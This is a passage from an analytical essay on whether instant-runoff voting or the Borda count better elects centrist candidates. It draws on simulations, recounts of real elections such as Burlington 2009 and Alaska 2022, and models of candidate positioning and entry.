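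If the camps are clearly unequal, IRV can hardly ever elect the Borda loser. When the larger camp has only one candidate, that candidate has a majority, and a majority winner is never the Borda loser in a three-way race. When the larger camp has two, an IRV winner from that camp has too much support to come last on points. Suppose 40 voters rank A, B, C, 25 rank B, C, A and 35 rank C, B, A. IRV still eliminates B and elects C, but C has 95 points and A only 80. McCune and Wilson found that exceptions occur only when the smaller camp's candidate stands near the middle and enough voters around the centre rank that candidate second. Those voters become scarcer as polarisation increases, so with unequal camps the rate falls instead of rising.

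Bullet votes also reduce the rate, but for a reason that reflects less well on IRV. If 35 per cent of each candidate's supporters in the second electorate rank only their favourite, just 13 of B's 20 ballots transfer to C. The lone left candidate, A, then wins the final round by 48 to 45. A is the furthest of the three from the median voter, though not the Borda loser.

Plurality would also elect A in the second electorate, with or without bullet votes. McCune and Wilson find that plurality sometimes does better than IRV on this test in highly polarised electorates, because the plurality winner tends to be the only candidate in a camp and has enough first places to avoid finishing last on points. The test therefore measures how far IRV departs from Borda, but it doesn't reliably measure how extreme the winner is.

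### The same test on real elections

McCune and Wilson also looked for Borda losers among the winners of 1,854 real elections (325 from Australia, 1,128 from Scotland and 401 from the United States). Most of these elections had more than three candidates, so the researchers applied IRV's eliminations until three remained. For one set of counts, they also completed each bullet vote using the second preferences of other voters with the same favourite.

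With completed ballots, the IRV winner was the Borda loser in one Australian election, one American election and 17 Scottish ones, or about 1 per cent overall. If the ballots are not completed, the number of such elections depends on how the Borda count scores unranked candidates. It is four under the average count, 11 under the pessimistic count and 60 under the optimistic count, and 57 of those 60 are Scottish. Nearly all the Scottish elections fill several seats, and parties often run more than one candidate. When McCune and Wilson kept only one candidate per party, the Scottish figure under the optimistic count fell from 57 to 13.

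The American case under the pessimistic count is the 2021 election for Minneapolis's second ward. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037 in the final round, after IRV had eliminated Cam Gordon by 79 votes. Worlobah had the lowest pessimistic Borda score, with 7,691 points to Gordon's 7,807 and Arab's 8,361. But Gordon was lowest under the average count and Arab under the optimistic count. Arab beat Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab, so the election wasn't a case of a squeezed centrist losing to a wing candidate.

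Two other cases do look like centre squeezes, the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, and a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah. In both, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner and elected the candidate who was the Borda loser under the optimistic count. In Lismore, also in New South Wales, the winner of a state seat in 2015 was the Condorcet winner but also the Borda loser under the optimistic count. By the standard of majority rule, the optimistic count looks mistaken in that case.

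In real elections, the rates at which IRV elects the Borda loser are far below the 8.86 per cent simulated for two equal camps. They stay far below it even after McCune and Wilson filled in the missing preferences, so truncation alone can't explain the gap. Few real elections seem to combine two evenly matched camps with a strong third candidate close to one of the other two, as the polarised model often does. But a low rate of Borda losers doesn't mean that centre squeezes are equally rare, because IRV can eliminate a centrist and still elect someone with the second-highest Borda score.

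### Total satisfaction as the test

Social utility adds up all the voters' satisfaction with the winner, whereas distance from the median voter ignores how far everyone else is from the winner. In McCune and Wilson's version, a voter's satisfaction falls in proportion to their distance from the winner, so the best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance from the voters. McCune and colleagues describe Merrill's 1984 study as a search for the rules that maximise social utility, and Holliday and Pacuit's 2024 study as a return to that search. Holliday and Pacuit use spatial models with varying numbers of dimensions, and McCune and Wilson based their own electorates on these models.

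On a line, the median position has the smallest total distance to the voters, so the two standards usually favour the same candidate. In a polarised electorate, however, total distance may barely distinguish a centrist from a wing candidate. If half the voters stand at −1 and half at 1, a winner at 0 and a winner at 0.8 are both, on average, 1 away from the voters. As in the earlier 51–40–5–4 election, the centrist is clearly better only if voters' dissatisfaction rises more than in proportion to their distance from the winner.

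When the camps are unequal in size, the candidate nearest the median voter can have a larger total distance from all voters than a rival. If 60 voters stand at −1 and 40 at 1, a candidate at −1.3 beats one at 0.3 by 60 to 40. The winner's total distance is 110 and the loser's is 106, because the smaller camp loses more in total than the larger camp gains.

McCune and Wilson counted how often IRV elects the candidate with the lowest social utility of the three.

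| Electorate | Complete ballots | 35% bullet votes |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| Two equal peaks | 0.69% | 9.8% |
| Two peaks, 60/40 | 3.68% | 3.7% |
| Two dimensions, equal peaks on both | 2.70% | 21.2% |

With complete ballots on a line, the finalist nearer the median voter always wins IRV's final round. In a balanced electorate, this is rarely the candidate with the largest total distance from voters. That candidate wins more often when the camps are unequal, because the larger camp can outvote the smaller, as in the 60–40 example. Bullet votes make such wins much more common when the camps are equal. When one of the two candidates who share a camp is eliminated, bullet votes for that candidate don't transfer to the other, so the lone candidate on the other side can win from further out, as A did by 48 to 45.

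Plurality elects the candidate with the lowest utility much more often than IRV does. With complete ballots, a Condorcet rule generally elects this candidate slightly less often than IRV, and substantially less often only when the electorate is highly polarised. With bullet votes, the two rules elect this candidate at about the same rate.

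## What do real ballots show?

Many American cities and states publish the ballots from their IRV elections, so researchers can recount them under Borda. Well-documented centre squeezes occurred in two of these elections, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, and the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. In both, IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner when three candidates were left. Borda would have elected that candidate, however incomplete ballots were scored.

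### Burlington, 2009

Burlington's mayor, Bob Kiss, belonged to the Progressive Party. He faced Andy Montroll, a Democrat to his right; Kurt Wright, a Republican to the right of both; and two weaker candidates. After IRV eliminated the two weaker candidates, 8,829 ballots remained. Bristow-Johnson breaks them down as follows.

| First preference | Montroll second | Kiss second | Wright second | Nobody else | Total |
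|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 | 2,981 |
| Wright | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,294 |

Montroll had 28.9 per cent of first preferences and went out next. Kiss then beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. But on the same ballots Montroll beats Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664. (Other published tallies, such as 4,067 to 3,477 against Kiss, differ by a few votes.)

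The Borda totals below use 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. On bullet votes, each unranked candidate gets 0, ½ or 1 point, depending on which of the three methods described earlier is used.

| Candidate | Pessimistic | Average | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll | 8,661 | 9,589.5 | 10,518 |
| Kiss | 7,789 | 8,661 | 9,533 |
| Wright | 7,725 | 8,236.5 | 8,748 |

Montroll wins all three because only 865 ballots put him last, against 2,277 for Kiss and 3,375 for Wright. Including the two weaker candidates doesn't change the winner. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues give Montroll 26,162 points in the full field, ahead of Kiss on 23,405 and Wright on 23,046.

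Wright's supporters could have prevented Kiss's victory. Bristow-Johnson calculates that Montroll would have won if 371 of the 1,510 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second had reversed the two. Montroll would also have won, by a single vote, if 587 of those 1,510 voters and another 154 who ranked only Wright had stayed home. Burlington repealed IRV in 2010 but brought it back for city council elections in 2021.

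### FairVote's defence and the critics' answer

Alec Slatky defends the result in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, an essay for the campaign group FairVote. He argues that voters may prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival without liking that candidate much. He imagines a moderate with 10 to 15 per cent of first preferences running against a liberal and a conservative with 40 to 50 per cent each. The moderate is the Condorcet winner unless one of the others has a majority, and Slatky asks why an electorate that mostly wants to move left or right should always get the centre. He thinks Montroll failed to persuade enough people to put him first, and that electing him from last place out of three would have caused a louder outcry than electing Kiss did.

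Bristow-Johnson answers that electing Kiss gave more weight to the 3,476 voters who preferred Kiss to Montroll than to the 4,064 who preferred Montroll. He also points out that IRV's final round doesn't measure enthusiasm, because a ballot counts fully for Kiss if it ranks him anywhere above Wright. IRV's promoters had told conservatives that they could safely vote for their favourite, but 1,510 of them helped to elect Kiss, the candidate they liked least, by ranking Wright first and Montroll second.

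The critics have the stronger argument, at least on Burlington. Slatky credits IRV with defeating Wright, who led on first preferences, in favour of Kiss, whom more voters preferred to Wright. By that reasoning Montroll had a stronger claim than Kiss, since he beats Wright by 933 votes and Kiss beat him by only 252. Slatky needs to explain why first preferences should decide between Montroll and Kiss but not between Kiss and Wright. Montroll also had about twice the core support of the moderate in Slatky's example.

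But the critics' argument doesn't support Borda either. Bristow-Johnson holds that a preference for one candidate over another should count as one vote, however many places separate them on the ballot. Borda violates that principle, even though it happened to elect the same candidate as majority rule in Burlington.

### Alaska, 2022

In August 2022, Alaska held its first election under IRV, a special election for the US House seat left vacant by Don Young's death. About 190,000 people voted, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune compiled the ballots for *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022), and *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) reproduces the totals.

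| First preference | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

IRV eliminated Begich, who had 28.5 per cent of first preferences, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Only 4.4 per cent of ballots ranked him last, so a line with Begich in the middle fits the electorate quite well.

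| Candidate | Pessimistic | Average | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 189,076 | 211,585.5 | 234,095 |
| Peltola | 170,717 | 186,998 | 203,279 |
| Palin | 149,644 | 167,162.5 | 184,681 |

This squeeze resembles the typical one in McCune and Wilson's simulations, except that the lone candidate on the left won the final round instead of the more extreme of the two candidates on the right.

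If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had reversed that order, IRV would have eliminated Palin instead of Begich. Peltola could also have lost by gaining first-place votes. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, show that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, IRV would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. They argue that a good debate or a late scandal in an ordinary campaign could cause such a change without anyone voting strategically.

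Borda elects both compromise candidates comfortably because it values a second place at half a first. If last place is worth nothing and we use the average count for bullet votes, a second place must be worth at least 27 per cent of a first for Montroll to win, and at least 33 per cent for Begich to win.

### France, 2007

The French presidential election of 2007 didn't use ranked ballots, but polls and a field experiment allow a rough recount. France elects its president in two rounds, and the top two candidates in the first go through to the second. Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, won 31.2 per cent in the first round, the Socialist Ségolène Royal 25.9 and the centrist François Bayrou 18.6. Sarkozy then beat Royal by 53 to 47. The polls and the experiment provide estimates of how Bayrou would have done against each of them.

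| Source | Bayrou against Sarkozy | Bayrou against Royal |
|---|---|---|
| *Le Figaro Magazine* poll, 14–15 March | 54–46 | 60–40 |
| IFOP poll, 28 March | 54–46 | 57–43 |
| IFOP poll, 19 April | 55–45 | 58–42 |
| Faches-Thumesnil experiment, 22 April | 52–48 | 60–40 |

The first poll questioned 1,000 adults by telephone, according to *Large experimental studies comparing 4 different voting systems in France 2007*. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) use the IFOP polls to calculate Borda scores for the four leading candidates by adding up each candidate's percentages against the other three. In April, Bayrou scored 193, Sarkozy 180, Royal 164 and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen 63. The order was the same in March.

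For *A "winner" under any voting rule* (2009), Farvaque, Jayet and Ragot invited voters in two of the eleven polling districts in Faches-Thumesnil, a town in northern France, to rank the 12 candidates after casting their official vote. Of those who had voted, 60 per cent (960 people) took part in the experiment, and 893 filled in valid ballots. Only 3 per cent of these voters ranked a single candidate, while 41 per cent ranked all 12.

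Under IRV, Bayrou reached the final three with 27.5 per cent, behind Royal on 32.0 and Sarkozy on 40.6. He was then eliminated, and Sarkozy beat Royal by 54 to 46. Yet Bayrou won all 11 of his head-to-head contests. The Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate ranked last by the most voters, elected him by 52 to 48 over Sarkozy, even though the ballots were not single-peaked.

Adding up the published head-to-head percentages gives an approximate Borda result. With the four leading candidates, Bayrou scores 192, Sarkozy 185 and Royal 159. With all 12, Bayrou scores about 859, Royal 787 and Sarkozy 779. Bayrou wins either way, but adding the minor candidates, most of them on the left, eliminates Sarkozy's lead over Royal.

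Bayrou's majority over Sarkozy in the experiment is uncertain. Even a random sample of 893 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and these participants chose to take part. Le Pen's supporters were under-represented, as he won 12 per cent of the official vote in the two districts but only 6.7 per cent of first preferences in the experiment. When IRV eliminated him in the experiment, Sarkozy's share rose by 4.8 points and Bayrou's by only 0.4, so Bayrou's lead would probably have been narrower in a representative sample. The polls are better evidence that Bayrou would have beaten Sarkozy, though they asked about hypothetical contests.

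Even the official first-round shares don't fully reflect people's favourites. In an election-day poll cited by Balinski and Laraki, 31 per cent of Royal's voters, 25 per cent of Sarkozy's and 22 per cent of Bayrou's said strategic voting was the main reason for their choice. Balinski and Laraki ran their own experiment at three polling stations in Orsay, near Paris, where Bayrou did much better than nationally, with 25.5 per cent of the official vote. They asked people to grade the candidates instead of ranking them, and a third of the participants did not single out one favourite, as a ranking would have forced them to do.

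### How often does each rule miss the Condorcet winner?

Calia and colleagues compared several rules on the same 521 single-winner elections, most of them political. All the rules chose the same winner in 85 per cent of the elections. There was a Condorcet winner in 99 per cent, and IRV elected that candidate 98.4 per cent of the time, Borda 94.8 per cent and plurality 91.3 per cent. So IRV missed the Condorcet winner in about eight elections and Borda in about 27.

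Their version of Borda seems to have given at least one point to every ranked candidate, including the last, and none to unranked candidates, so being left off a ballot was worse for a candidate than being ranked last. This matters a good deal because they found that 42 per cent of voters in a set of 430 elections ranked only one candidate.

Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of Borda on 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. Two are the average and modified counts described earlier. A third, the "untreated" count, gives unranked candidates nothing and a last-ranked candidate one point. The other two, the quadratic and exponential counts, give extra weight to high rankings and score incomplete ballots by averaging. With six candidates, the quadratic count gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the exponential count gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Fox and Bruyns quote the IRV figures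 in the next table from Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, which used a different set of elections.

| Count | Condorcet winner lost | Majority favourite lost | Removing losers changes the winner | Leaving candidates off a ballot could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.1% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 22.3% |
| Modified | 5.5% | 1.3% | 9.6% | Impossible |
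| Untreated | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 46.6% |
| Quadratic | 3.3% | 0% | 5.1% | 17.8% |
| Exponential | 2.6% | 0% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| IRV | 1.1% | Impossible | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The "majority favourite" column covers only the 228 elections where a candidate won more than half of the first preferences. Borda rarely overrode such a majority, though critics often raise the possibility. The average count did so once, and the modified and untreated counts did so three times each.

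One of the untreated count's failures came in a two-candidate election for a council seat in San Leandro, California. Aguilar had 11,902 first preferences and Thomas 11,358, but Thomas won the count by 30,286 points to 30,226. Voters gave 2 points to their first choice and 1 to the other candidate if they ranked both, but 0 to the other if they ranked only one. More of Thomas's voters than Aguilar's ranked only one candidate. The pessimistic count used in the Burlington and Alaska tables can't produce this result, because it gives zero points to a last-ranked candidate as well as to an unranked one.

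The average count's one failure is a more serious warning about Borda. In a 2022 contest for the Alaska state house, the Republican Sarah Vance won a majority of first preferences, 4,960 of 9,519, against two independents, Louis Flora with 4,208 and Ginger Bryant with 351. But Flora wins the average count by 11,352 points to 11,259.5. Half of Flora's supporters ranked Bryant second, and Vance would win if Bryant were not in the race. The field is lopsided, like those discussed earlier. The result also depends on how incomplete ballots are scored, because 79 per cent of Vance's supporters ranked nobody else. Vance wins the pessimistic count by 10,343 to 9,336.

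Borda can also miss the Condorcet winner when two candidates are almost level. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley head to head by 92,222 to 91,153. Crowley would have won under all five versions of Borda because she had more second preferences, which outweighed his narrow majority.

### Why do the large studies favour IRV?

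In 2024–25, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections and concluded in favour of IRV. About 2,000 were political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland. The Institute also ran millions of simulated elections based on the Cooperative Election Study. It compared plurality, IRV, Bucklin, Condorcet methods, several versions of Borda and other methods. IRV and the Condorcet methods performed best. They were the least prone to spoilers (losing candidates whose presence changes the winner), mostly resisted harmful strategic voting and were unlikely to elect "weak" or "fringe" candidates. IRV and the Condorcet methods nearly always chose the same winner in real elections. Condorcet methods looked slightly better in the simulated ones, but the Institute thinks IRV has practical advantages.

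Borda's success in Burlington and Alaska doesn't contradict this, because those elections are well known for IRV's failure to elect the Condorcet winner. Looking only at such cases can show where Borda would have done better than IRV, but not where it would have done worse. Going by Calia and colleagues' figures, even if Borda had elected the Condorcet winner in all eight elections where IRV didn't, it would still have failed to do so in 27 others.

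Most real elections also don't resemble a centre squeeze. In Calia and colleagues' data, the Condorcet winner usually leads on first preferences too, so a rule that relies on first preferences seldom goes wrong, and Borda's weight on lower preferences creates more errors than it removes. Fox and Bruyns's results fit this explanation. Of their five versions, the exponential count gives first preferences the most weight and misses the fewest Condorcet winners. In the Alaska special election, though, it only narrowly picks the Condorcet winner, Begich, with 454,203.5 points to Peltola's 451,465.

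Neither study separates out elections with a centrist between two strong camps, so the overall rates don't measure how often each rule elects a centrist in that position. Some of the Institute's tests measure other things, such as resistance to strategic voting. The evidence suggests that IRV is more likely than Borda to elect the Condorcet winner in a typical American election, and less likely to do so in a squeeze, though squeezes are uncommon.

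### Would people have cast the same ballots under Borda?

All these American recounts use ballots cast under IRV, where ranking a second candidate can't hurt the first. People might have voted differently if second places earned points. Fox and Bruyns accept this limitation but expect strategic voting to have little effect on whether the Condorcet winner wins.

That seems too confident for versions of Borda that reward bullet votes. In Alaska, 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich second. Under the pessimistic count, Peltola would have won if 18,360 of them, or 39 per cent, had left Begich off their ballots. In Burlington, 873 of the 2,043 voters who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second could have elected Kiss by leaving Montroll off.

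The average count gives the compromise candidates better protection. Peltola's supporters couldn't have elected her by leaving Begich off their ballots or ranking him last, as long as everyone else voted as before. If enough of them had tried, they would have elected Palin. Peltola would have won if a little over 21 per cent of the voters on each side who ranked Begich second had put him last. That share is close to the 19 per cent of majority voters who buried their second choice in Forsythe and colleagues' laboratory elections without polls.

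Recounts under rules that don't use rankings need still more guesswork. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) estimates the result under approval voting and under STAR voting, in which people score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a head-to-head count. Clelland finds that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR and that Peltola would probably have won under approval. The approval result depends on assumptions about how many candidates each voter would have approved of, which a ranking doesn't show.

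The rule might also change who stands and how they campaign. A party that expects a Borda count has reasons to nominate extra candidates or to tell supporters which candidates to leave unranked. Recounting IRV ballots cannot capture these effects.

### Elections held under Borda-type rules

Nauru and Slovenia have held public elections under Borda-type rules, so their voters knew that lower preferences would earn points. But neither country is a good test of whether Borda helps a centrist.

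Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, inherited IRV from Australia but changed the count in 1971, apparently to avoid complicated vote transfers. Reilly traces the new method, now known as the Dowdall system, to the secretary for justice, Desmond Dowdall. According to *Legal Framework* (2016), voters choose 19 members of parliament from eight districts with several seats each.

Nauru's Dowdall weights (1, ½, ⅓ and so on) make its system "much more majoritarian" than Borda's own, in Reilly's words, and give a broadly acceptable minor candidate less chance against a strong leader. Under these weights, the centrist loses both of the American squeeze elections if each candidate left off a ballot gets the average of the unused values. Peltola wins in Alaska with about 119,300 points to Begich's 116,100. In Burlington, Wright wins with 5,414 to Montroll's 5,393 and Kiss's 5,380,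 although Wright would lose to either of them head to head. With three candidates, the weights in effect make a second place worth a quarter of a first. Montroll would need a second place to be worth slightly more than that to win, and Begich would need it to be worth much more.

Reilly suggests that Nauru, a socially diverse country with a long record of stable democracy, may lend some support to the claim that Borda favours moderates. The evidence is weak because Nauru had no formal parties when he wrote, and family, tribe and religion mattered more to voters than left-right politics, so it is hard to say who the centrist was in any district. Its government also changed 16 times between 1968 and 2000, mostly through votes in parliament. Nauru kept IRV for by-elections, but with only a few hundred voters in most districts and different numbers of seats at stake, comparing them with general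 elections would reveal little. Kiribati's use of Borda within its parliament is better evidence about coordinated voting than about centrists.

Under its former *National Assembly Elections Act*, Slovenia used the Borda count, with equal point gaps between ranks, to elect one deputy each for its Italian and Hungarian minorities. These were single-winner public elections, so they resemble the contests discussed here more than Nauru's do. But they took place within two small communities and outside the main competition between parties, so they are a poor guide to a polarised national electorate.

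Fox and Bruyns still list Slovenia among Borda's users, but the country abandoned it in February 2021. According to GOV.SI's *Elections to the National Assembly*, the government considered the method too complex and replaced it with a single round of voting. The *National Assembly Election Act*, as it stood in February 2024, gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes and settles ties by lot. Being a voter's second choice therefore no longer helps a compromise candidate for either seat.

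## Does either rule push candidates toward the centre?

Candidates can change their positions to suit the voting rule, or decide not to run. A rule that often eliminates centrists could still produce moderate winners if it gave the leading candidates a reason to move towards the centre, and a rule that rewards centrists might make little difference if none ran.

### Cox's cutoff

In 1987 the political scientist Gary Cox worked out when all the candidates can stand at the same position without any of them gaining by moving. *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) restates his result. It covers every rule that gives points by rank, which includes plurality and Borda but not IRV.

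If all the candidates stand together, voters can't tell them apart and rank them at random, so each gets the average number of points. A candidate who moves slightly to the left gets first place from every voter on that side and last place from everyone else. The move pays only if enough voters are on that side. Cox's cutoff is the smallest share of voters that must lie on each side of the group to keep everyone there:

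cutoff = (first-place points − average points) / (first-place points − last-place points).

Under Borda, the average score is halfway between the scores for first and last place, so the cutoff is always one half. Only the median has half the voters on each side, so the candidates can settle together only there. Plurality's cutoff with *k* candidates is 1 − 1/*k*, which is more than half with three or more candidates. No point has more than half the voters on each side, so a candidate always gains by moving away from a shared position.

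| Rule | Cutoff, three candidates | Cutoff, five candidates | Where all can settle together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67 | 0.80 | Nowhere |
| Nauru's weights | 0.58 | 0.68 | Nowhere |
| Borda | 0.50 | 0.50 | At the median only |
| Fewest last places | 0.33 | 0.20 | Anywhere among the middle third or three-fifths of voters |

Cahan and colleagues assume that voters are evenly spread, but this argument depends only on how many voters are on each side. Under Borda, candidates therefore still meet at the median even when the electorate is split into two camps.

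For example, suppose three candidates stand at 0.5 and voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1. Each candidate averages 1 Borda point per voter. If one moves to 0.4, that candidate gets 2 points from each of the 45 per cent of voters to the left of 0.45 and nothing from the rest, for an average of 0.9. The other two average 1.05, so the candidate who moved loses. Under plurality the same move would win, with 45 per cent of the vote to 27.5 per cent for each of the others. But if all three stood at 0.4, one could move to 0.42 and average 1.18 Borda points, so they wouldn't all stay there.

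No other arrangement of three candidates is stable under Borda. If they stand apart, at least one is alone at an end of the field and can gain points by moving inwards. With four or more candidates and evenly spread voters, Cahan and colleagues prove that Borda has no stable arrangement with candidates at different positions. Under plurality, four candidates can settle in pairs at 0.25 and 0.75. Under Nauru's weights, some candidate always has a reason to move, whether the candidates stand together or apart.

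These results show where candidates would stay once there, but not that they would move there in the first place. In a polarised electorate, a candidate at the median can lose under Borda if both rivals stand on the same side, as in the lopsided fields discussed earlier. The best position then depends on where the rivals stand, and may be closer to the middle of the candidates' positions than to the median voter.

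### Narrow promises and broad ones

Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, uses Cox's result to ask how large a group of voters every candidate can safely ignore. Suppose there are only two policies, Left and Right, and all *k* candidates support Right. A candidate who switches to Left is ranked first by everyone who prefers Left and last by everyone else. The switch fails if Left voters make up less than 1/*k* of the electorate under plurality, or less than half under Borda.

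A low threshold encourages narrow appeals, but a very high one lets candidates ignore a majority. If voters choose only whom to vote against, the threshold is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Candidates may then avoid the policy most voters want, because if only one candidate supported it, everyone opposed to it would vote against that candidate. Myerson considers a threshold of one half ideal and notes that approval voting also achieves it.

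Myerson also considers a budget that can either give voters an average of 1 euro each or pay for a public good worth more than that to everyone. Suppose the good is worth 2.5 euros to each voter and three candidates all promise it. One of them could instead offer 2.6 euros each to 38 per cent of voters and nothing to the rest. That candidate would win under plurality, because the other two would have 31 per cent each, but would lose under Borda, averaging 0.76 points to the others' 1.12.

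The narrow offer would also fail under IRV. One of the two candidates promising the public good would be eliminated, and the other would receive those votes and win by 62 to 38. IRV has the same threshold of one half as Borda in Myerson's two-policy example because votes transfer between candidates who agree. The two rules differ when candidates move away from the centre on both sides.

### Leaving the median under IRV

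The next table returns to three candidates, X, Y and Z, with voters evenly spread from 0 to 1.

| X | Y | Z | First preferences (X, Y, Z) | IRV result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Each has an equal chance |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45%, 27.5%, 27.5% | Y or Z beats X, 55 to 45 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 45%, 7.5%, 47.5% | Z beats X, 52.5 to 47.5 |
| 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 48%, 4.5%, 47.5% | X beats Z, 50.5 to 49.5 |

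X gains first preferences by moving to 0.4 but loses any chance of winning, so no candidate who wants to win will move away from the median while the others stay there. Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak (2015), in *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule*, report that the median is the only position where all the candidates can settle together under IRV, as it is under Borda.

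But once X has moved, Z can turn an even chance of winning into a certain victory by moving to 0.55, which eliminates Y. Under Borda, the same move would fail because Y would win with an average of 1.075 points, against 1 for Z and 0.925 for X.

Squeezing out Y doesn't necessarily produce an extreme winner. Once Y is eliminated, whichever of X and Z is nearer the median wins the final round, so X has a reason to return to 0.46. IRV therefore gives the two leading candidates a reason to move towards the centre, even though it eliminates the candidate already there. The same incentive exists in any two-candidate race, and it has an effect only if the candidates are free to move.

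In other models, IRV candidates needn't end up at the median. Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, describe a model by Callander in which candidates who only want to win may all stand at the median or settle at polarised positions. Merrill also inferred from his 1984 simulations that candidates trying to win under IRV or plurality might settle away from the median.

### Who decides to run?

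Dellis and colleagues assume that candidates can't change position. Voters don't believe a promise to carry out any policy except the candidate's own favourite, so each potential candidate decides only whether to run. Running has a cost, and potential candidates care which policy wins. Their favourite policies are at the median or at equal distances to its left and right.

In this model, at most two candidates run under either IRV or plurality, and they never share a position. If two run, one is on the left and the other on the right, and each wins half the time. They must be far enough apart that each thinks stopping the other is worth the cost of running, but close enough that a centrist who entered would lose, or would gain too little to justify that cost.

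To win under plurality, the centrist needs the most first preferences, but under IRV the centrist only needs to avoid having the fewest. Suppose a centrist entered against a polarised pair, and first preferences split 45 per cent for the left, 30 for the centrist and 25 for the right. The centrist would lose under plurality, so the pair would be safe. Under IRV, the candidate on the right would be eliminated and the centrist would win by 55 to 45, so the pair would face a centrist challenger unless the cost of entry deterred one.

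If the electorate is symmetric, though, the two wings have equal shares, so a centrist who gets more votes than one wing also gets more than the other. Dellis and colleagues conclude that IRV then permits essentially as much polarisation as plurality. The earlier limits for a centre squeeze then apply under both IRV and plurality, so if voters are evenly spread, the left and right candidates can be as far out as 1/6 and 5/6 without losing to a centrist.

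Under Borda in the same model, by contrast, a centrist who entered between the two candidates would always win, however polarised the voters are, so only the cost of running can keep the centrist out.

In *Robust Electoral Competition*, Atkinson and Ganz consider the threat of a third candidate entering essential when the electorate is polarised. They compare the two main parties to neighbouring pizza shops. If one shop stops competing on price, the other can raise its prices too, unless a third shop can open. Likewise, if one party stops appealing to the median voter, perhaps because its primary voters want someone more extreme, its rival can safely do the same. They argue that in a polarised electorate IRV gives the major parties much the same conflicting incentives as plurality, and they favour a Condorcet rule, under which a moderate third candidate could enter and win.

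This is consistent with the findings of Dellis and colleagues, although the two papers seem to disagree. In the entry model, IRV never permits more polarisation than plurality, but it permits less only if the electorate is lopsided. Many American states and districts may well be lopsided, so IRV could reduce polarisation there. It is least likely to do so where the two camps are equally matched.

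### Could extra candidates keep the centrist out?

A voting rule can also change how many candidates run on each wing. *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak, 2013) shows how this can undo the effect of a reform that seems to help the centre. In its example, voters choose a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and their preferred rates are twice as dense between 40 and 60 per cent as elsewhere. Under plurality, the most extreme rates that can win are 30 and 70 per cent.

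If every voter must instead vote for two candidates, each wing has a reason to run two, so that its supporters' second votes stay within the wing rather than going to a centrist. This makes it harder for a centrist to enter and widens the range of possible winners to between 22 and 78 per cent. IRV doesn't have this effect because it is independent of clones.

Dellis and Oak don't analyse Borda, but under that rule identical extra candidates on the wings wouldn't keep the centrist out, however many there were. As with the clones discussed earlier, the centrist is at risk from extra candidates whom voters agree are slightly worse than the originals.

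### Does IRV reward moderation in divided societies?

The political scientist Donald Horowitz has long argued that IRV can reduce ethnic conflict. If no party can win on its own group's first preferences, he reasons, parties will seek second preferences from other groups and moderate their demands to get them. Benjamin Reilly makes a similar case, drawing largely on Papua New Guinea. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman reply with evidence from Fiji and a spatial model in which IRV doesn't reliably favour moderate parties.

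Both sides could be right. Suppose, for example, that an ethnic majority and minority each have a hardline party and a moderate one, and nearly everyone ranks both of their own group's parties above the other group's.

| Party | First preferences | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority hardliners | 35 | 155 |
| Majority moderates | 25 | 185 |
| Minority moderates | 22 | 162 |
| Minority hardliners | 18 | 98 |

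(The Borda totals use 3, 2, 1 and 0 points and assume that voters rank the other group's moderates above its hardliners.)

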